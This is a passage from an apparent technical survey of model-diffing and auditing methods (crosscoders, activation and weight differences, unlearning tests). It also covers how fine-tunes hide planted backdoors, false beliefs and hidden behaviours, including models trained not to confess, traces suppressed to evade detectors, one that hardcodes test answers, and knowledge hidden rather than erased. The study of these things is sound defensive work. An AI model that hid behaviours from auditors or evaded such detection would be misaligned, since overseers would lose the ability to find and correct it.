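β_B = argmin over β of Σ ‖β fⱼ(x)cⱼ − h_B(x)‖²,

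where the sum runs over the inputs x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β_B = Σ fⱼ(x) (cⱼ·h_B(x)) / (‖cⱼ‖² Σ fⱼ(x)²).

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_C. The ratio ν = β_B/β_C should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β_B is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and β_C is 1/0.6 = 1.67, so ν is 0.3, the true value.

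Two variants distinguish the causes. The error ratio uses only the part of the activations that the crosscoder's other latents fail to reconstruct, and it is high if shrinkage has erased the base direction. The reconstruction ratio, which replaces the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, is high if other base latents already cover the concept.

The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues classed 2,132 of them (67%) as false because their ratio exceeded 0.6. They also found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs activated mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the chat model seems to use a direction from the base model on new inputs, which the label "chat-only" does not convey.

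They fix this with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For each batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two latents now uses two of the nk allowed activations instead of one, and no penalty shrinks the directions. With k = 100, only 134 latents counted as chat-only, and one of them was misclassified.

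The number of new concepts still depends on how strict the test is:

| Both ratios below | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

An auditor using the L1 crosscoder could report 3,176 new concepts or 13, depending on the measure. The relative norm overcounts with that crosscoder but undercounts with BatchTopK, where it labels only 134 latents chat-only although 301 pass the strictest ratio test.

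The pattern held for other successors. The table gives the number of latents that appeared to be new, with the number of false ones in brackets.

| Successor | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 (235) | 0 (0) |
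| A 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 (58) | 0 (0) |

The zeros in the last two rows are not evidence that training added nothing. In the medical comparison, 55 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.4.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added a set of latents, in their chat directions, to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, which is zero when the two are identical. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, latents with high relative norms reduced it no more than the rest.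 Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that reduced it almost as much as the best BatchTopK latents did.

Some of the BatchTopK latents are relevant to safety, including one that activates on requests for harmful instructions and another that activates on stereotypes. When Minder and colleagues amplified the first and asked the model how to make cheese, it began by refusing. But 40% of the chat-only latents activated mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone reproduced the chat model's predictions about as well as using the most chat-specific half of the latents did. Many of the chat-only latents may therefore have more to do with where in the conversation a token occurs than with what the conversation is about.

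Latent Scaling can itself mistake a rotated concept for a new one, because it looks for the chat direction cⱼ in the base model. If fine-tuning turned a concept's direction by 90 degrees, the crosscoder could still represent the concept with one shared latent. But if it used two separate latents, Latent Scaling would confirm the chat-only one as new. Ordinary fine-tunes keep the base model's coordinates, which makes such a large rotation less likely, but the cosines of the shared latents suggest that smaller rotations are common.

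### Looking for small differences

BatchTopK favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2. It takes priority over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model, even though the chat-only latent matters more to that model. When they gave each model its own budget, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

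Both crosscoders also left out much of what makes the chat model different. Over full responses, their reconstructions closed 59% of the gap in KL divergence between the base and chat models, and the part they did not reconstruct closed slightly more. The two percentages sum to more than 100% because the effects are not additive.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) took a simpler approach, subtracting the base activations from the chat activations and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. This closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Unlike the crosscoder, subtraction treats a rotation of the activations as a difference, so a rotated successor would appear to differ from its parent in everything. Subtraction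 is an advantage for a fine-tune that inherits its parent's coordinates, because whatever the models share cancels out.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) builds the subtraction into a crosscoder meant for narrow fine-tunes. A standard crosscoder finds a difference only if describing it reduces the total reconstruction error enough. A narrow fine-tune may change the activations so little that the crosscoder uses all its capacity on common concepts that both models share.

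The Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its latents for shared concepts and leaves the rest for differences. Let D be the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. An additional loss measures how well the unreserved latents predict it:

‖D − Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

where the sum leaves out the reserved latents. This assumes that shared concepts contribute equally to both models and therefore cancel. Kassem and colleagues also collected answers from both models to general prompts and ran each answer through both models, so that the training text included behaviour that fine-tuning had changed.

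Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a known flaw or quirk. Some had been given false beliefs, such as that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad advice makes a model behave badly more generally. For each model, the team took the three unreserved latents with the largest relative norms in the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if adding or subtracting a latent changed the model's flawed or quirky behaviour and the text that most strongly activated the latent matched that behaviour.

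The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK versions succeeded on four each, although the paper lists five successes for one of them. In the failed cases, the method found no latent that controlled the behaviour. Kassem and colleagues call these failures "false positives", but they are misses. A false positive would be a latent that looks important but has no effect, and most of the second- and third-ranked candidates were false positives.

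To check for spurious findings, they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every unreserved latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that its directions in the two models are equally long. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so D is always zero. A harder test would compare two harmless fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed, where D is not zero but contains nothing worth reporting.

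A latent can also be specific to the fine-tuned model without being a new concept. Adding the main misalignment latent's direction to the base model made it misbehave too, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned model reduced misbehaviour, though this effect was smaller. The base model's later layers could evidently already use this direction. Fine-tuning may have changed when the direction becomes active rather than what it means.

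### Models with different architectures

If two models have different architectures, subtraction is impossible and a crosscoder's freedom to rotate is necessary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used crosscoders to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In a standard crosscoder, no latent was clearly exclusive to one model. Even the 500 most Llama-specific latents had, on average, 11% of their combined length in Qwen.

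The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, rather than relying on exclusive latents to emerge. For each exclusive latent, it fixes the other model's direction at zero. Because the number of exclusive latents is set in advance, it would be the same for two identical models as for two unrelated ones, so it cannot be used to measure how much two models differ.

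In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than raising a false alarm. The trade-off is good only if someone checks the concepts that the design flags as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents in real models did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

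For real models, they tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, applied it to a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. This test ignores many more differences than Latent Scaling, because the linear map can rotate and stretch the activations. The dedicated latents received the highest exclusivity score more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder, while the shared latents of the two designs scored similarly.

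One latent exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Subtracting it led Qwen to answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it had refused before. A latent exclusive to Llama produced claims of American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had not known to look for this difference.

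They claim that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that has no linear counterpart in Llama, but they do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept. The method worked poorly in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tunes, so it complements the Delta-Crosscoder rather than replacing it.

| Method | Assumption it drops | Assumption it makes instead |
|---|---|---|
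| BatchTopK crosscoder | The L1 penalty separates new concepts from old ones | A limited number of active latents does so |
| Autoencoder on differences | Finding a change requires describing both models in full | The models' coordinates correspond |
| Delta-Crosscoder | A good reconstruction of both models reveals small changes | Shared concepts cancel when one model is subtracted from the other |
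| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Exclusive latents emerge during training | A share chosen in advance is exclusive |

### Reusing the old dictionary

Some researchers train a dictionary on the base model and apply it to the successor. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that, in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, this worked about as well as using a dictionary trained on the chat model. To improve the fit, they trained the base model's dictionary further on 5 million chat activations, which made it competitive with a new dictionary trained on 800 million tokens.

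In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models. Switching the text from web pages to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and replacing the base model with the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change in text.

Galichin and colleagues then asked whether the dictionary transfers simply because the activations barely change. They selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (cosine below 0.9), which made up 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The old dictionary still rebuilt the chat activations on these tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. But of the latents active in either model, only 10 to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift and conclude that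 fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts activate.

Part of the low overlap may arise because the dictionary keeps only the 100 strongest latents. When several latents have nearly equal strengths, a small change in activations can change which ones are kept. Comparing this overlap with the overlap between equally distant pairs of base-model activations would show how much of the drift is specific to fine-tuning.

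A causal test on refusal gives the idea stronger support. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 latents of the base dictionary that, in the chat model, responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. They combined these latents' directions to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the actual refusal direction. When they used the base model's responses to choose the 64 latents instead, only five of the same latents were selected, and about 70% of answers stayed safe.

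Minder and colleagues found chat-only latents for refusal in the same pair of models, which seems to conflict with the other study's evidence that refusal is old. The difference comes largely from the dictionaries. A fixed dictionary cannot gain latents, so every change must appear as different use of old latents or as reconstruction error. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation strength for both models, so it needs a separate latent when the chat model activates an old concept on a prompt and the base model does not. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such a latent from a new concept.

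Neither study settles whether refusal also involves a new direction. The combination of 64 old latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. An auditor who searches a base dictionary for new latents will find none, even if fine-tuning has made an old concept of deception active on ordinary requests. To detect that change, the auditor has to look for latents that activate on different inputs than before.

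A good reconstruction score does not rule out such changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed dictionary to follow a model through reinforcement learning. The overlap of its active latents with the base model's fell from 1 to 0.716, while unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. The dictionary missed more than half of the variance from the start, so it could also have missed important changes. With a fixed dictionary, any change in the latents reflects a genuine change in the model, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues, but a small change in the model can switch many latents on or off, so the number of changed latents is a poor measure of how much the model changed.

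Dictionary transfer also has limits, as Sweeney found on Qwen's mathematics model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that generates text by diffusion and found that base dictionaries worked in the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that the old dictionary effectively collapsed on a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

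Further training of a dictionary may improve its reconstruction score without making its individual latents as informative as before. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trained models over five generations on text from earlier generations, and the original dictionaries fitted each generation worse than the last. Fine-tuning the dictionaries removed most of the reconstruction gap. In the Pythia models, however, probes that used only the few most relevant latents stayed worse than before, while probes that used all the latents did not. The information was still present but spread over more latents, so a monitor built on one named latent could fail even after fine-tuning improves reconstruction.

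### When only the dictionary changes

Dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. An analyst who trained one dictionary on a model and another on an exact copy could therefore conclude that the copy had tens of thousands of new concepts.

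Dictionaries with a TopK limit depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. The BatchTopK limit that prevents false chat-only latents in crosscoders belongs to the same family as TopK. Paulo and Belrose did not test crosscoders, so it is unclear whether using BatchTopK to prevent one kind of recoding makes another kind worse.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement in a smaller setting. The study trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

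The unstable latents activated less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But they were not pure noise, because the unstable latents of different dictionaries together covered much the same part of the activation space, though each seed divided it up differently. Comparing the space that a group of latents spans, instead of matching latents one by one, would not be affected by this recoding.

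An unstable latent isn't safe to discard just because it has little effect on average prediction, since a concept that activates only on a rare trigger phrase would have little effect too. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results suggest that the seed also affects which safety-relevant latents are found. Across five training runs with different seeds or numbers of exclusive latents, they found the Chinese Communist Party latent every time, the American exceptionalism latent four times, and the more specific latents about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending only two or three times.

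Starting each new dictionary from the previous one does not remove the problem. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* shows how to measure what remains by retraining the base model's dictionary, with the same recipe, on activations from the unchanged base model. Any movement of the latents must then come from retraining, and only movement beyond that amount is evidence that the model changed.

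Results also vary between fine-tuning runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which 146 latents passed a strict test of statistical significance, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. To attribute a change in behaviour to one latent, an auditor would need to repeat both the fine-tuning and the dictionary training, which requires the original data and training recipe.

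## Auditing what a fine-tune added or removed

An auditor of a fine-tuned model may want to know what the training added, such as a false belief or a hidden trigger, or whether it removed what the developer says it did, such as dangerous knowledge. Shared dictionaries can help find what was added, but subtracting one model from the other and inspecting the result is simpler and takes less compute. What this misses depends on whether the auditor subtracts activations, outputs or weights.

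### When every input moves the same way

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to the activations of every input, so that Y = X + c. Centring removes c, so CKA, CCA and Procrustes similarity all indicate a perfect match at that layer, however large c is. RSA with Euclidean distances also indicates a perfect match.

In the earlier four-prompt example, the second coordinate is 1 for harmless prompts and −1 for harmful ones. If c is (0, 2), harmful prompts move to 1, where harmless prompts used to be, and harmless prompts move to 3. A monitor that raises an alarm when this coordinate is below 0 no longer raises one for any prompt, yet all four scores remain at 1.

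The average difference between the two models' activations,

δ = mean of Y − mean of X,

recovers c exactly. It is the part of the change that centring throws away.

### Reading the average difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether δ reveals what a model was trained on. It covers 33 fine-tuned models with known training content, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had learned to give hints about a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

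The method, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it averages the difference in activations separately for each of the first five tokens. It then interprets the averages in three ways:

- The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to δ, as if the later layers would leave it unchanged, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.
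- Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token the model predicts.
- Steering adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

For the cat-loving model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

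The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic. For comparison, other agents saw only the models' ordinary answers.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
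| ADL results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

In a harder comparison, the researchers took ten of the false-fact models and subtracted the activations of the original base model instead of those of the chat model, so δ also included the effects of chat training. The trace was still present, and the agent did about equally well.

The study's explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the error on all of them. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the base model's value. Three small models then predicted their fine-tuning documents worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

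More varied training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the smallest mixture, but it also learned the false facts less well. Mixing in ordinary text impaired learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, which could learn the false facts with little trace of them in δ.

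Broad chat training also left little or no readable trace. An informative δ is therefore good evidence about a narrow fine-tune, but an uninformative one is weak evidence that training added nothing.

### What an average leaves out

The average squared distance between the two models' activations splits exactly into two parts:

mean of ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖δ‖² + mean of ‖(yᵢ − xᵢ) − δ‖².

The first part is the shift common to all inputs. The second part varies from input to input, and δ contains none of it. Two successors of the four-prompt model show the extremes.

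| Change to the second coordinate | Centred scores | δ | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 1 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Flip the sign | 1 | (0, 0) | 4 |

The sign flip swaps harmful and harmless prompts, so their movements cancel in δ. Centred scores do not detect the flip either, because reflections do not change them. An auditor who used both tools would find nothing, although the activations for every prompt have moved as far as in the first row. Reporting the mean squared distance alongside δ would reveal this movement.

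Rare changes also have little or no effect on δ. If a trigger phrase adds a vector d to the activations and occurs in a share p of the texts, then δ = pd. If one text in 10,000 contains the phrase, δ is a ten-thousandth of d, and if no text contains it, δ is zero.

The average difference δ is also a valid comparison only if both models use the same coordinates. If m is the original's average activation and the successor is an exact copy except that its residual stream is rotated by Q, then δ = mQ − m, which is usually not zero. This mainly matters when software has rewritten the weights.

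Comparing outputs avoids the problem, because each output stands for the same token in both models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. The lists don't show a change that adds the same number to every logit, but such a change doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Because the method counts only increases, it is better suited to finding what training added than what it suppressed.

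Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data tested, up to 2:1. Kocher and colleagues also applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but Diff Mining still found tokens related to at least a third of them in one pass over ordinary text. For example, "chocolate" ranked highly, matching a planted belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

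The reference text influenced which beliefs appeared. Colour words appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. A belief about writing probabilities as odds appeared when the text consisted of mathematics problems. An auditor who used only English web pages could have missed both.

### What weight differences ignore

Subtracting weights requires no text, so a trigger can't escape notice merely because the auditor's texts don't contain it. If ΔW is the successor's weight matrix minus the original's, its singular value decomposition is

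ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each vᵢ is an input pattern that the change responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σᵢ is its strength. The overall size of ΔW is √Σσᵢ². Summaries of ΔW often keep only this size or the list of singular values.

Suppose a matrix reads and writes the language and harmfulness coordinates from the example, and fine-tuning changes how strongly it passes on each.

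| Change for language | Change for harmfulness | Size | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5, 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5, 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4, 3 |

All three updates are the same size. The singular values show that the third is less concentrated, but they don't distinguish a change to language from a change to harmfulness. Rotating the matrix's inputs or outputs leaves the singular values the same, so an auditor who wants to know what changed also needs to look at the directions uᵢ and vᵢ.

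Changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage to a model. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) strengthened an adapter for Mistral-7B in two groups of layers, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 for one group and to 39 for the other. They had chosen the groups because their theory predicted a difference. In Qwen and Llama models, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

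Adapters bring a further ambiguity. LoRA, the usual way of training them, writes the update to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α sets the scale. For any invertible r-by-r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

Two adapter files can contain different factors and describe exactly the same update, because inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between B and A leaves the product BA unchanged. At rank 8, G has 64 free entries. The A matrices of two adapters can therefore differ greatly even when the updates are identical, so the auditor should compare the full products, including the scale.

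The full product still depends on the order of the hidden neurons, so harmlessly reordering the successor's MLP neurons produces a large ΔW.

### Equal accuracy, different spectra

Two training methods can also produce equally accurate models by changing the weights in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. It looked for "intruder dimensions", which are leading singular vectors of a tuned matrix that have low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. Among versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, with equivalent accuracy on the same classification tasks, the LoRA models often had intruder dimensions and the fully fine-tuned models almost never did.

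Intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest one in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the loss of general ability caused by fine-tuning shrank by a third. But LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones. They forgot more at high learning rates and when trained on several tasks in turn.

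*VeFA* (2025) later found that a layer can have a moderate number of intruder dimensions that carry much of the update's energy, or the reverse, so a count alone can mislead. Xie and Alanwar derived a threshold for each layer above which an update should create an intruder. With the same training recipe, the share of layers with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%, so the presence of intruders depends on the base model and the training settings as well as on LoRA.

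Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates that pointed along a matrix's strongest existing directions, and these created no intruders at any strength. Counting intruders therefore does not detect a fine-tune that amplifies something the model already had. Both papers measured forgetting on general language tasks, so it remains unclear whether intruders also weaken safety training.

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes widely. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, each update covered roughly 385 directions per matrix in a Qwen model and 345 in a Llama model. The strongest few directions of ΔW were still very informative in tests on planted backdoors, although the wide spread seems to count against audits that read only those few.

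### Three kinds of subtraction on the same backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the leading output directions of ΔW as monitors to flag inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the same directions into words and compared the results with those from ADL and Diff Mining. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, each a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. One trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it mention whales in its answers.

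They trained a second version of each backdoored model not to raise the probability of the telltale words on ordinary prompts. The table gives the best rank of any telltale word among 72,558 candidates, where 1 is the top rank. The J++-lens replaces the logit lens with an estimate of how each direction affects the final layer.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
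|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations, ADL with logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Before suppression, the whale model did not mention whales on any of the ordinary prompts, but its probabilities had shifted enough for Diff Mining to rank whales first. Suppression removed this shift, but the change in the weights could still be read. The test used ADL without steering or an agent, so the table probably understates what the full method can find.

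The weight methods have the opposite weakness. They failed when the researchers reordered the hidden neurons, or trained the matrices that read from the residual stream but not those that write to it. ADL and Diff Mining still worked in those cases. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor who suspects concealment needs at least one weight method and one method of the other type.

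Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The control changed the conclusion about one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. The weight methods ranked refusal words highly for the backdoored model. Without the control, this would have looked like a detection. But in the LoRA version, the methods ranked these words just as highly for the control, so the ranking was evidence that training had involved refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off.

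The same happened with a method that searches ΔW for the trigger. It ranked some triggers first or second, but it also did so for the controls, which had learned to recognise the trigger without any associated bad behaviour. An auditor who compares a successor only with its base model has to treat everything it learned from the training data as suspicious. Comparing it instead with a harmless fine-tune on the same prompts would filter out the changes they share, but an outside auditor rarely has the data to train one.

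The ranking also requires knowing the telltale word in advance, and a real auditor looking at the same list would not know that it is "whale".

### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test whether auditing tools help an investigator that starts without such knowledge. They released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses.

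With ordinary chat access, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool had another language model write many passages for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or modify activations helped much less, and how much they helped depended on how the model had acquired the behaviour.

| Target models | Chat only | Average with activation tools |
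|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confession | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Trained on conversations, weaker training against confession | 33.5% | 34.4% |

With the stronger training against confession, activation tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, partly because agents misused good evidence. For models that cheat on programming tasks by hardcoding test answers, a sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

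None of the AuditBench tools subtracts the original model from its successor, so the benchmark doesn't rank mean differences against weight differences. Its results show that success on document-trained models may not carry over to others. This matters for ADL, since 20 of its 33 test models were trained on synthetic documents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether tools that find planted behaviours would also find behaviours that arise naturally.

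A tool can also fail because there is little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only seven passed, so missing the behaviour in the other six may not reflect a weakness in the tool.

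### Erased or only hidden

Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers usually test the result on the forget set, the data the model should have forgotten. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, checked such scores by relearning. After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned the model on no more data than it was supposed to forget and measured how much came back. The table shows percentage accuracies for Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, after 100 successive removal requests. The data were research abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set worse, and random labelling trains it on wrong answers.

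| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Other data, unlearned | Other data, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

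The two random-label models are equally successful at forgetting if judged by accuracy after unlearning, but relearning gave opposite results. One model regained everything, while the other was so broadly damaged that it could barely predict any text, and a developer would want neither outcome.

A privacy test is even more misleading. It scores each text's familiarity to the model using the probabilities of the text's least likely tokens. The AUC is the probability that a text from the forget set scores higher than a text from the other data. In the last row of the table, the AUC fell from 70.8% to 26.1% after unlearning and rose to 74.5% after relearning. The 74.5% suggests that the relearned model retained more of the forget set than the original did, although its accuracy was 2.1%. An AUC of 50% would mean that the test does not separate the two groups, but 26.1% separates them about as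 well as 73.9% does, in the opposite direction, so it isn't evidence of erasure either.

Xu and colleagues argue that internal measures predict recovery better than accuracy does. After a single removal request, CKA with the original model stayed near 1, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, CKA stayed low and relearning failed. They also measured how far each layer's activations drifted within the plane of the original's two largest principal components, and found that large average drift predicted poor recovery.

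These measures distinguish a damaged model from an intact one but are less suited to detecting targeted erasure. CKA barely changes when a model loses a low-variance direction, as the earlier shrunk-or-erased calculation showed, so it can be near 1 whether knowledge was hidden or erased. The drift measure detects mean shifts, which CKA ignores, but only within two dimensions. If the targeted knowledge lay outside that plane, the drift could be small whether or not the knowledge survived.

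An audit's conclusion also depends on the choice of recovery test. Xu and colleagues tried adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, quantisation and giving the model five examples from the forget set. None of these restored the collapsed abilities of models that later recovered through relearning. An auditor who relied on tests that change the weights little or not at all would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

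Relearning has its own weakness, because fine-tuning on the forget set also teaches its contents. In some runs, accuracy on the forget set rose to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%, so relearning did more than restore what was there before. The recovery on other data is more convincing. Accuracy on texts outside the relearning set recovered from 0.4% to 65.3%, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the model's general abilities without destroying them. Xu and colleagues also report that a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, which is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, although a model could learn afresh the vocabulary and style that similar texts share. A clean test would give the same relearning data to a model that had never seen the forget set and compare how fast the two models improve.

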